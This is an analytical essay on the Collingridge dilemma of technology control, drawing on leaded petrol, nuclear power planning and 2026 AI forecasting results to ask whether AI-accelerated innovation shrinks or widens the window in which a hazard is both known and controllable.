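# The Collingridge dilemma when AI speeds up innovation

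## What Collingridge's dilemma says

The Collingridge dilemma, or dilemma of control, is a problem of timing in governing technology. A technology is easy to change early on, before anyone knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, changing the technology is expensive and slow. The dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar at the University of Aston in Birmingham, who described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. It has recurred in debates about regulating new technologies ever since.

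### The book and its argument

Collingridge worked from the late 1970s to the early 1990s in science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other. Genus and Stirling revisited his writings in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* because they found that later authors cited the dilemma far more often than they engaged with its reasoning. Collingridge asked whether people can control their technology at all, and he considered this one of the most pressing questions of his time. To him, control meant giving people who are normally left out a say in which technologies a society builds, as well as setting safety rules. He distrusted the large firms, government bodies and hired experts who usually made these decisions. His examples came mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, above all nuclear power and pollution, though he also looked further back to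 the history of the motor car.

The book starts from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. Someone must know that the technology does or will do harm, and someone must be able to change it to prevent that harm. Collingridge argued that the two conditions seldom hold at the same time. In the early stages people know too little to justify control, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He used the car as an example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but no one could have foreseen smog, leaded fuel or whole cities depending on driving. These problems are now well known, but very little about the car is easy to change.

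Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, points out that Collingridge never wrote the dilemma down as a formal argument. Two premises and a conclusion capture it:

1. While a technology is still easy to change, people know too little about its harms to justify changing it.
2. By the time people know enough about its harms, the technology has become costly and slow to change.
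3. So attempts at control come either too early to have good grounds or too late to be easy.

The argument rests on the unstated assumption that the early stage leads straight into the late one. Knowledge of a technology and dependence on it usually both grow gradually. If knowledge grows far enough first, people have some years in which they know what to do and can still do it. Croy's main objection is that many technologies, perhaps most, are in this position, between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, objects from the historical record. Industrial democracies have cut many kinds of pollution and run civil aviation with very few deaths, so the dilemma is false if it means that control is impossible. It still holds as a claim that control tends to get harder as knowledge grows, more so for some technologies than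 for others. This reading is the useful one, and it requires testing each premise case by case.

### The basic terms

The knowledge condition holds when people know enough about a hazard and its causes to choose a response and justify it. For example, a family who have had headaches all winter do not meet the condition until a carbon monoxide alarm goes off next to their boiler.

The control condition holds when someone has the technical, legal and political means to carry out that response at a bearable cost. Suppose the family rent their house. They know about the boiler, but only the landlord may replace it, so they lack control if he does not answer the phone. A whole society needs a wider range of means. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, and a shortage of any of them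 can stall a response that everybody agrees would work.

Entrenchment is the process by which other technologies, firms, habits and investments come to depend on a technology, which makes it hard to change. A country wiring its first house can choose any shape of electrical socket. Once every house has that socket and every lamp and kettle has a plug to fit it, changing the shape means replacing all the sockets and plugs, even though the socket itself is no harder to redesign.

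Corrigibility, in Collingridge's sense, is how easily people can discover that a decision about a technology was mistaken and correct it. It depends on both how long the mistake takes to notice and how hard it is to undo. (AI safety researchers use the word differently, for a system that accepts correction from its operators.) Someone who moves to a strange town and rents for six months has made a highly corrigible decision, because they will notice noisy neighbours within a week and can leave with a month's notice. Someone who buys a house there would notice the neighbours just as quickly, but their decision is much less corrigible because leaving is much harder.

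### Lead in petrol

The history of leaded petrol is long and well documented, and Collingridge had a connection to it. But it fits the dilemma less well than one might expect.

In the 1910s General Motors wanted engines with higher compression, which gave more power but made ordinary petrol ignite too early, a fault that drivers heard as "knock". On 9 December 1921 its researchers found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol cured it. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) recounts that lead was not the only additive that worked, or even technically the best one, but a penny's worth would treat a gallon. Ethyl alcohol gave the same result when it made up 10 to 20 per cent of the fuel. It is hard to say what alcohol would have cost. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, who led the General Motors research, put alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, while in 1925 the Ford Motor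 Company reported a production cost of 10 to 20 cents. At the time of the discovery nobody had sold any leaded petrol, so General Motors could have given it up and lost little except the profits it hoped for, which Midgley expected to be about $36 million a year.

Doctors had known for centuries that lead is a poison, but nobody had measured the effect of everyone breathing small amounts from exhaust pipes for years. Needleman and Gee trace the first specific warning to 1922 in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. That year a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The head of the service asked the chairman of General Motors about this. Midgley replied that the company had given it very serious thought but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, fourteen months after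 the discovery.

In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive died within days, after hallucinations and fits of violence, and several cities and states banned the fuel. The Public Health Service called a conference in May 1925. Industry speakers argued that no one had shown any harm to the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public or the government noticed. The manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales for some months in 1925 while a committee of experts investigated. Replacing leaded petrol would have been easier during those months than at any later time, because it was barely two years old and off the market, and some two dozen other industrial countries were routinely using alcohol blends to prevent knock, according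 to a US Commerce Department report from May 1925.

The committee had seven months for its study. It examined 252 people, including garage hands, chauffeurs and factory workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban at present. It also warned that wider use and longer exposure might cause harm that its small study could not detect, and it asked for publicly funded research to continue. The Public Health Service never did that research. Needleman and Gee write that the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors conducted and paid for all the studies over the next forty years.

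Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist and Ethyl's medical director, dominated those studies. He found lead in workers who did not handle the additive, and later in farmers in a remote Mexican village, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and therefore harmless. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had kept finding lead contamination in his samples while measuring the age of the Earth, showed that Kehoe's inference was wrong because everybody carried lead that industry had spread. Patterson and his colleagues estimated that modern people had about 600 times as much lead in their bodies as people did before industry. The domination of a field by one or a few experts later became known as the "Kehoe problem". Genus and Stirling discuss it as one of the obstacles to good monitoring that Collingridge identified.

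By then, removing lead from petrol looked much harder. Leaded fuel had taken 70 per cent or more of the American market by the mid-1930s. Refineries made it, filling stations stocked it, and car makers had raised the compression of their engines to suit it. In 1973 the average gallon of American petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead, and the country was adding some 200,000 tons of lead to its petrol each year. That year the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a reduction in steps to 0.5 grams per gallon. The agency estimated that this would waste 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while industry advertisements put the figure at a million. Ethyl and the chemical company DuPont sued, won in 1974 and lost on appeal in 1976. The limit fell to 0.1 grams in January 1986, and leaded petrol was banned completely for road vehicles in January 1996, seventy-one years after the conference.

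Health was not even the first thing that moved the car industry. To meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, General Motors planned to fit catalytic converters, devices that clean exhaust gases with platinum, and lead ruins the platinum. (General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, which presumably made the decision easier.)

The best evidence on children came later still, in 1979, when Herbert Needleman and colleagues published a study of lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children. Children with more lead in their teeth had lower intelligence scores, by about five points on average. That October, one of Collingridge's doctoral students finished a thesis on how Britain might reduce lead from petrol, *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (McEvoy, 1979). McEvoy judged most of the evidence for harm at everyday doses to be barely circumstantial and thought that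 conclusive proof might never come, but he also saw that waiting for it could mean permanent damage to children. Since he could not put a value on the benefit of cutting lead, he calculated what each method would cost per microgram reduction in blood lead. A government could then treat that cost as an insurance premium and decide whether it was worth paying.

Britain and West Germany both decided in 1971, on scientific advice, to reduce lead in petrol. West Germany reached 0.15 grams a litre in 1976, but Britain didn't decide on that limit until 1981. Needleman and Gee suggest that Britain may have moved more slowly because it had the largest European plant making the additive. The two countries had access to much the same science, so the difference in pace must have come mostly from how hard it was to control lead in each country.

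Studies of Germany's phase-out of leaded petrol found no significant cost to the economy as a whole, and the World Bank estimated in 1996 that the savings in health care were worth more than ten times the cost of switching. Between 1976 and 2000, the average lead level in American children's blood fell from 13.7 to 2.0 micrograms per decilitre.

The history of leaded gasoline therefore supports the second premise's claim that late control is slow much more than its claim that it is expensive. It gives weaker support to the first premise. In 1925 several leading experts thought they knew enough to keep the fuel off the market until someone had shown it to be safe. Others held that a ban required proof of harm to the public. That proof was missing, and it stayed missing for decades, in good part because the companies that sold the additive also paid for the research. Whether the first premise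 holds depends on the facts and on how much proof a society demands and from whom.

### Correction in place of prediction

Collingridge thought that technology could still be controlled, but that most attempts to escape the dilemma went wrong by trying to predict better. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people will always make mistakes and that no decision can be fully justified in advance. Decisions about young technologies are made under ignorance, which means that nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them. He therefore favored choosing options that can be corrected later, continuing to look for signs of error, and keeping other options open. He admitted that this costs money. Croy replies that a developer who can predict nothing cannot tell how much to spend on keeping decisions correctable. This seems right as far as it goes, since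 the developer needs some rough idea of how bad the mistakes might be.

### The pacing problem is something else

Writers on regulation often mention the dilemma together with the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. The phrase rests on a contrast that Larry Downes drew in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) between technology, which changes exponentially, and legal and social systems, which change in small steps. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem that puts more weight on social causes and implies that technologies should be controlled pre-emptively, while they are young.

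That conflates two problems. The pacing problem concerns the speed of institutions, and it can exist even where everyone understands the harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of car exhaust, where societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they start cleaning them up, even for pollutants whose effects are familiar. Lead paint is a starker example of law coming long after the harm was known. By 1925 there was ample evidence that it poisoned small children. Much of Europe banned it between 1909 and the 1930s, chiefly to protect painters, but the United States didn't ban it for interior surfaces until 1971.

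The dilemma can exist even where laws can be passed quickly. A parliament able to pass any statute overnight would still not have known in 1908 what to write about cars. Faster lawmaking helps with the pacing problem, but it doesn't help lawmakers foresee a technology's effects. The implied remedy, pre-emptive control aimed at particular harms, is also not Collingridge's, because it requires foresight that he thought was unavailable.

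### What a speedup might change

AI systems now do part of the thinking, designing and experimenting in many fields of research, which speeds up the work. This AI-accelerated innovation matters for a period that the bare dilemma leaves out, the control window. The window opens when people know a hazard well enough to act on it and closes when action can no longer work without unacceptable sacrifices. For leaded petrol, the window was long. Governments acted half a century late and still got most of the lead out of children's blood, but lead remained in the soil, and the action came too late for children who had already grown up with it. A new pathogen or weapon may leave no time for such a delay.

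Faster invention could shorten the window in which a hazard is both known and controllable, because a technology would come into wide use sooner while studying its harms took as long as before. Needleman had to wait for children to lose their teeth, and AI could not speed that up. But AI could also lengthen the window by finding some hazards earlier, or by producing a safe substitute before people depend on the dangerous original. A speedup may affect the two premises differently, and its effects may vary between biotechnology, materials research and weapons science. If AI makes invention much faster, does the window shrink, vanish or grow?

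## Whether harms can be known before a technology is in use

Under Collingridge's first premise, the control window opens only after a technology has spread. Experts warned against leaded petrol in 1925, which gives some reason to doubt this. People can learn of a hazard from established theory, tests, experience of use, or seeing what others choose to do with the technology. Theory and tests can reveal hazards before anyone uses the technology, so whether the premise holds depends on how many serious hazards neither would reveal.

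### Four ways to learn of a hazard

Theory gives the earliest warnings. An engineer who knows how much diesel a new generator will burn can calculate its carbon dioxide emissions before anyone builds it, because burning diesel releases carbon dioxide in any engine. The calculation takes almost no effort. But theory covers only mechanisms of harm that are already known.

Tests start a little later because they need something to test. They can reveal a harm that no theory predicted, but only if it appears at the doses, within the time and among the number of subjects tested. They can easily miss rare harms. If 300 people try a product and none falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be one in a hundred, because at that rate about one in twenty groups of 300 would have no cases. Among a hundred million users, the same rate means a million sick people. The committee that studied leaded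 petrol in 1925 knew that its study was too small to rule out such harm.

Using a technology reveals much of what tests miss. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit discovered how car exhaust turned into smog in the 1950s, after Los Angeles had filled with cars. But people learn little from experience about rare disasters, because most of those who run a dangerous system never see one. Airlines and nuclear operators partly make up for this by carefully recording small failures and learning from them.

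Other harms depend on what people decide to do with a technology. Smartphones make roads more dangerous when drivers read messages on them, and examining a phone in a laboratory won't show how many drivers will do this.

### Familiar harms from new technologies

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental law professor Edward Parson argues that a new technology need not bring a new kind of harm. Technologies do much of their damage through flows of material or energy, such as exhaust gases and factory waste, and scientists understand many of these flows well. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements," he writes. If a factory's new process releases mercury, toxicologists already know what mercury does and can trace it through air and water without understanding the process. Parson finds that most of the major successes in environmental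 and safety regulation over several decades involved harms of this type. Regulators often acted late even in these cases, but for reasons other than ignorance of the harm.

Most of the bitterest environmental disputes of the past half century began when scientists discovered that products or processes already in wide use were causing harm in a way nobody had known about. Examples include smog, the build-up of pesticides in food chains (which Rachel Carson made famous in the early 1960s), acid rain, and the damage that refrigerant gases do to the ozone layer. Some of the chemicals in Carson's book had been under suspicion for thirty years before Theo Colborn and her colleagues found, in the 1990s, that they also disrupt hormones, at much lower concentrations.

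A newly discovered mechanism is at first an uncertain claim. Some scientists honestly doubt it, the firms it threatens doubt it for other reasons, and outsiders have trouble telling the two kinds of doubt apart. Parson therefore expects newly discovered mechanisms to be better predictors of trouble and delay than new technologies are. He leaves climate change off his list because scientists had known the basic mechanism for more than a century and had good evidence of its importance two or three decades before politicians took it up. The dilemma's first premise therefore doesn't explain what went wrong with climate change.

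This sorts past cases well, but it is harder to use in advance. Every mechanism on the list looked like no risk before it was discovered. An assessor who searches a new product for known dangers and finds none cannot tell whether the product is safe or has a danger that nobody has discovered yet.

Cruder knowledge can help. Genus and Stirling take from Collingridge the idea that knowing how similar decisions turned out may be enough to avoid the biggest mistakes, even when nobody knows how the technology at hand will behave. Liebert and Schmidt (2018), in *Ambivalences at the core of the scientific-technological dynamic*, suggest some traits to look for. One is persistence in the environment, which the ozone-destroying gases had. Another is deep intervention in natural processes that would be hard to reverse, as with gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild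 population. Chemists can often measure persistence before a product goes on sale. Measuring it doesn't reveal what the harm will be, but it does show whether any harm would last.

Harms that depend on behaviour are also hard to assess early, because it is difficult to predict how people will respond to a technology. When cars use less fuel per mile, people drive more, which can undo up to a third of the saving. Economists had to measure even this simple response. Prediction is harder for versatile technologies, such as smartphones or genetic engineering, because nobody can list all their uses.

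Even so, Parson notes that the worrying cases tend to involve old temptations, such as taking a benefit now and accepting harm later, or joining an arms race because the other side might. An assessor can often recognise the temptation early, even if they can't predict how many people will give in to it. That number matters less for catastrophic misuse, because one person could be enough. If there is a cheap method for making deadly viruses, an assessor can know before the public starts using it that someone might use it to kill.

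### Assessing research by its purposes

Technology assessment studies the consequences of technologies in order to advise decision-makers. The Collingridge dilemma has long been a problem for the field because it implies that this advice will come either too early to have any content or too late to be of use. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt, who work in the field, argue in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) that the dilemma rests on assumptions that no longer hold. Collingridge assumed that innovation runs in a line from science to market, that the knowledge worth having is knowledge of consequences, and that control comes from outsiders, such as politicians, rather than from the researchers themselves.

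Critics of the Collingridge dilemma object mainly to its claim that a technology's effects are hard to know early. Much research, including much that is described as basic, now has a declared purpose from the start because funding programmes require one. Assessors can ask whether that purpose is good and whether the work could achieve it without having to predict the future. Schmidt (2022) goes further in *Technology and the future*, arguing that assessors can identify even side effects and risks very early, because many new technologies build on or combine older ones whose faults engineers already know a good deal about. He gives future nuclear technology as an example.

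The method works best when a technology's purpose and its hazard coincide. In the 2010s some virologists set out to make highly lethal influenza viruses transmissible between mammals, and anyone who read that aim could see what might go wrong. The method works much less well for leaded petrol, because its purpose, to stop engines knocking, was unobjectionable. An assessor in 1921 would have needed Schmidt's other argument, about predecessors, and would have made some progress with it, since lead had been poisoning people for centuries.

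Schmidt also discusses synthetic biology, the design of new organisms or parts of organisms, where his approach reaches its limit. He takes the field's central idea to be the use of self-organisation for technical ends. Liebert and Schmidt explain that this makes prediction hard because self-organising systems pass through unstable phases in which a tiny disturbance can have a large effect, and the wanted and unwanted results may be impossible to separate. An early assessment can usefully establish that a technology will be unpredictable, but that doesn't identify a hazard that anyone could write a rule about.

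### The trouble with speculative harms

Assessors who reason from visions and purposes may end up debating things that will never exist. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) made this complaint about the ethics of nanotechnology. He noticed a recurring form of argument that starts with a possibility, such as a device that might one day read thoughts directly from the brain, and moves to a consequence, such as the end of mental privacy. It then demands action now, as if the possibility were a fact. In one of his examples, if medicine could make people immortal, withholding the treatment might well be like murder. Some enthusiasts conclude that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder.

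Nordmann has three objections to such arguments. He says that they present credulity as foresight, and that they use scarce ethical concern on incredible futures while real developments go unexamined. He also thinks the questions they raise are unintelligible. His later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, gives one reason: by the time a transformative technology is part of daily life, people and their values will have changed with it, so when we judge it now, we are judging on behalf of people whose values differ from ours.

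He does not object to preparation. Firefighters train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power plant without needing a theory of the future, because similar accidents have already happened. But he warns that too much attention to imagined futures can keep people from seeing the present. He writes that policy makers and technology assessors were so preoccupied with what the latest science might bring that they overlooked fracking, an old idea that was already spreading.

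Nanotechnology is a good test of both positions because it attracted worries of both kinds. In the 2000s, some groups urged governments to prepare for molecular manufacturing, which they said would bring worldwide abundance within 20 to 50 years and upend the economy. Meanwhile, toxicologists began to ask whether very small particles of ordinary substances might be poisonous. Nordmann considered the particles the genuine problem, and his choice still looks right almost twenty years later, since the particles are in many products and molecular manufacturing has not arrived.

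Liebert and Schmidt's method would also have raised the question of whether nanoparticles are toxic, perhaps sooner. The declared purpose of making them is to obtain properties that the same substance lacks in larger pieces, which is a reason to suspect that old safety tests on the larger pieces no longer apply. Only new tests can settle whether the particles are toxic, but toxicologists can use the declared purpose to work out what to test before the product is in wide use. Nordmann, by contrast, describes the toxicity question as one that turned up "after some time of waiting", and people could be harmed during that time if they are breathing the particles.

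His rationing of concern also works poorly for catastrophes. A remote harm can deserve more attention than a likely one if it would be large enough, and it may be too late to prevent once it becomes a present problem. His criticism is strongest against scenarios that require several unproven breakthroughs in a row. It is much weaker against a case like mirror life, which means bacteria made of mirror-image molecules. Nobody has built such bacteria, but biologists infer their danger from what they already know about immune systems. It is therefore sensible to judge a speculative harm by how many of its steps rest on established science and how bad the outcome would be.

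### What AI forecasters can do

AI might improve early knowledge of hazards, and forecasting is the skill researchers have measured best. In a forecasting tournament, entrants estimate the probability of outcomes that will be known by a set date, such as an election result, and the organisers score the estimates afterwards. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on its benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but a year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

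The newest results, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), compare ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, but luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

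Unlike most tournament questions, questions about hazards are conditional. A regulator wants to know what will happen to bees if farmers adopt a pesticide, compared with what would happen if they didn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to think this ability is improving gradually but still falls short of the best humans. Questions about causes are also harder to score, because only one of the two outcomes can be observed. The institute's researchers therefore have AI systems forecast a strategy game called *Freeciv*, because the researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

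A deeper limit is that forecasters need questions to answer, and Collingridge's ignorance is the condition in which nobody can list them. In 1908 the world's best forecaster could have given an excellent probability that sunlight would turn car exhaust into smog over Los Angeles, but only if someone had thought to ask. The tournaments score answers to questions that other people have written. They are also a poor test of skill with very small probabilities, since a few hundred questions cannot show whether a forecaster can tell a one-in-a-thousand disaster from a one-in-a-million one.

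AI systems can also search far more papers than any committee could read, which should reveal sooner the hazards that have been described but ignored, roughly as climate change was for decades. Simulation can extend theory to cases that are too numerous or too slow to work out by hand, such as predicting the toxicity of many molecules from their structure. But a simulation of car exhaust written in 1940 would have left out the reaction that makes smog, because nobody knew of it yet. A model that learns from data could do somewhat better by detecting that a new substance resembles harmful ones, even if nobody can explain why those are harmful. However, it needs records of past harm, which are scarcest for the newest kinds of technology.

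### Forecasts of AI's own progress

The timing of many future hazards depends on how fast AI improves. If AI systems can design a dangerous molecule two years from now, a regulator who expects this in ten years will prepare too late, however well anyone understands the molecule. The track record of AI forecasts therefore matters for biology and chemistry too.

In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. What they promised within six months mostly arrived within six to eighteen.

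Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts in a survey about AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, were mostly close. The large miss was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, in 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
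| Score on Cybench in 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd's own forecast) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| AI solves a maths problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 (median of AI researchers) | apparently September 2026 | Todd |

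Todd attributes many of his errors to doubt about whether the faster progress seen in 2024 would last. He often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster trend held. This counts slightly against Nordmann, who mocked charts that extend accelerating progress into the future. But he was objecting to extending one trend in computing to all technology, and 18 months of a trend holding in AI doesn't justify that.

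AI forecasters miss some of the same developments that human forecasters miss. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

Forecasters were much more accurate about AI's economic effects. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been one. AI's capabilities advanced faster than expected, while its effects on society arrived about as slowly as expected. If that pattern holds for the technologies AI helps invent, there will still be some warning of hazards that require millions of users. A hazard that requires only one capable laboratory could arrive as soon as the capability does.

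### Choosing what to investigate

Before testing for a harm, people must decide which of many vague suspicions are worth the time and money. Researchers call the general skill of choosing what to investigate "research taste", and two studies in 2026 measured parts of it in AI systems. Neither study concerned hazards, but assessing a technology early requires a similar skill.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested how well models come up with research ideas. Six language models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals below the human papers, slightly in presentation and most of all in chance of success. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. This is discouraging for finding new mechanisms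 of harm, which starts with an idea nobody else has had. However, the experts were judging the proposals' promise, not their results, and experts have misjudged unusual ideas before.

Models are improving quickly at designing experiments once someone has set the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts open-ended tasks from AI research and measured how much computing each needed for its experiments. A researcher who matches the best human expert's score with half the computing counts as having twice the taste. By this measure, the leading models' ability has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

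The two studies suggest that AI will help with testing suspected hazards sooner than with identifying the right hazards to test for. How much it helps with testing will vary by field. An experiment in AI research is a computation, so a better design reduces the computing it needs. In toxicology, a better design may reduce the number of rats needed, but researchers still have to wait for illness to develop.

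### Acting before proof

Even with better forecasts and tests, people will often have to decide about a technology while the evidence is thin. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio for an international group of governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Measures that governments take early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may occur before any protection is in place. The review is about the risks of AI systems themselves, but a regulator faces the same choice over a new microbe or a new solvent.

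Faster invention makes it harder to know a technology's harms before it is in use. If laboratories produce twice as many new substances a year and a study of long-term harm still takes ten years, people will have to decide whether to use twice as many substances before the evidence is available. Liebert and Schmidt add that basic research and technology have become difficult to tell apart, so that a flaw built in at the start takes effect sooner, and attempts to correct it later can hardly succeed.

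Parson wants assessments to explore how a harm might come about, through questions such as "how might people want to use this capability?", and to require less proof than a scientific journal would. He would also let regulators impose controls before they know exactly which ones they need, as long as they can tighten or loosen them later. He accepts that some of these controls would be stricter than necessary.

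Simple arithmetic supports him up to a point. If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £1 billion, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above one in a thousand. The larger the possible harm, the less certainty is needed to meet the knowledge condition. But the calculation requires a probability, and nobody has a good way to estimate one for the worst harms.

When physicists were building powerful particle colliders at Brookhaven in the United States and at CERN near Geneva, a few experts thought that collisions between heavy nuclei might just possibly start a process that would destroy the Earth. Others called this impossible. The only direct test was to run the experiment, and comparisons with better-understood processes gave only weak evidence that the chance was not large. The physicists studied the risk, judged it acceptable and switched the machines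 on. No disaster followed, but Parson thinks they may simply have been lucky.

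## How control over a technology is lost

Collingridge's second premise is that late control is costly and slow. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost", and Genus and Stirling list several processes that he thought would raise it. Most of these processes work slowly, as people come to rely on a technology. Copying, which he did not stress, can end control before anyone relies on the technology.

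### Dependence

Entrenchment starts with ordinary economic advantages. Pearson (2016) lists four that the economist Brian Arthur identified: scale, learning, adaptation and network effects. The petrol car had all of them. Factories made each car more cheaply as they made more cars, and mechanics got better at repairing them. People came to expect petrol cars to stay and planned their lives around them. Each new driver gave businesses more reason to open filling stations, which made cars more useful to every other driver. A rival engine starts without these advantages, even if it is better. A society can therefore stay with a technology after the reasons for choosing it have gone, as typists have with the QWERTY keyboard.

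A society can lose control over a technology without anyone opposing change. Opposition usually follows, though, because the firms and workers whose income depends on the technology have good reason to defend it.

People can also lose sight of the alternatives. *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (Kuilman, 2025) gives the example of antibiotics, which ended most research on bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. Hospitals now have bacteria that resist antibiotics, and bacteriophage treatment is decades behind where it might have been. Kuilman leaves open whether bacteriophages would have worked any better, and nobody can know because the research was not done.

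Kuilman also argues that AI systems become entrenched within months or a year, while infrastructure takes years or decades, and cites how fast ChatGPT changed office work. But people can adopt a technology quickly without depending on it. An office that recently started using a chatbot can go back to its old methods if the people who know them still work there. Products invented with AI may also take as long to become entrenched as earlier products did. A chemist might design a new solvent in a week with AI, but factories still have to refit their equipment before they depend on it.

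### Large units and long lead times

Collingridge studied nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He found that inflexible technologies tend to have long lead times, large units and high capital costs, and to need special infrastructure.

A long lead time delays the discovery of a mistake. If a power station takes ten years to build, its owners may order the second and third before the first has produced anything. Large units are hard to abandon partway through construction, because something like a dam is useless until it is finished. When capital costs are high, owners spend most of the money before the plant opens, so they will keep it going as long as it earns more than it costs to run, even if building it was a mistake. Specialized infrastructure can rarely be used for anything else.

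Large units make cheaper products when all goes well, so choosing flexibility means giving up that saving. Suppose a town can buy one large power station for £1 billion or twenty small ones for £60 million each, £1.2 billion in all. If the technology turns out to be useless, the town loses the whole £1 billion on the large station. With the small ones, it might find out after buying three and lose £180 million. On these figures, the small stations are the better choice if the chance of failure is above about one in five. Where nobody can estimate the control cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs.

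It can take a long time to tell whether a large project was a mistake. A 1977 article by Henderson put the net loss from Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors at up to £2.1 billion, and the programme became known as one of the British state's most expensive errors. Forty years on, Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* agrees that the government managed construction very badly, but concludes that the country will miss the reactors when they close.

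### The hedging circle

Collingridge described a trap in energy planning that he called the hedging circle. Planners have to decide years ahead how many power stations to build. They fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they assume that demand will grow quickly. Once the stations exist, there is plenty of electricity to sell, and consumers use more of it. The planners take this growth as proof that their forecast was right and use it to justify the next round of building. Saving energy or building small local plants looks riskier to them because they count only a shortage as an error.

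France in the 1970s comes close to this. Fraysse notes in *How did France revolutionise its energy mix in the 1970s?* that the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), had anticipated a possible squeeze on the oil markets. Official forecasts, like those of most Western countries at the time, assumed that electricity use would double every ten years. According to *Nuclear Power*, a critical history by the French campaign group Global Chance, the report behind the large reactor programme of 1973–4 predicted that France would use 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but it used about 430.

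The utility also encouraged demand for electricity. EDF's *L'énergie des Français depuis 80 ans*, a company history, describes how the utility developed electric heating and hot water and brought "modern comfort" into the home. Global Chance blames the policy of "all electric, all nuclear" for the wide use of electric heating, which wastes energy and raises demand on winter evenings. According to Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, energy planners had asked how to get more energy when they should have asked what people wanted it for. A family with a cold house may be better off with insulation than with another heater.

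The French figures fit only part of Collingridge's circle. Electricity consumption rose by two thirds between 1975 and 1985, from 181 to 303 terawatt-hours, and electric heating was presumably one reason. But the forecast for 1985 had been 400. If consumers had used all the new supply, the planners might never have noticed their error. The gap was plain by the end of the 1970s, yet EDF kept building at much the same pace until about 1985 and cancelled no orders. Global Chance says this left France with a lasting surplus of nuclear capacity, which held back energy saving and renewable power.

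American utilities cancelled 138 reactors at various stages of planning and construction, more than the 103 operating in the country when Global Chance made the comparison. So utilities can stop building even very large units, though at a cost. France's nuclear surplus also had a benefit its planners had not been aiming for, since nuclear power emits almost no carbon dioxide.

Better forecasting probably wouldn't break the circle. *Long-Term Energy Forecasts* (2002) concludes that no method can predict energy demand accurately and consistently over decades, because people keep inventing things and changing how they live. Shorter lead times would help more, because planners who can build a plant in two years need to forecast demand only two years ahead. AI might speed up the design, but construction would still take time.

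### Competition and expert dogmatism

Competition can stop firms or countries from changing course even when each would like to. Collingridge thought it narrowed the options, because rivals put their effort into being the best at the same thing. He also thought it weakened criticism of the technology itself. Once car makers were competing on engine power, a company that gave up leaded fuel when its rivals didn't would probably have sold less powerful cars. The pressure is greatest in an arms race, where stopping alone may seem dangerous.

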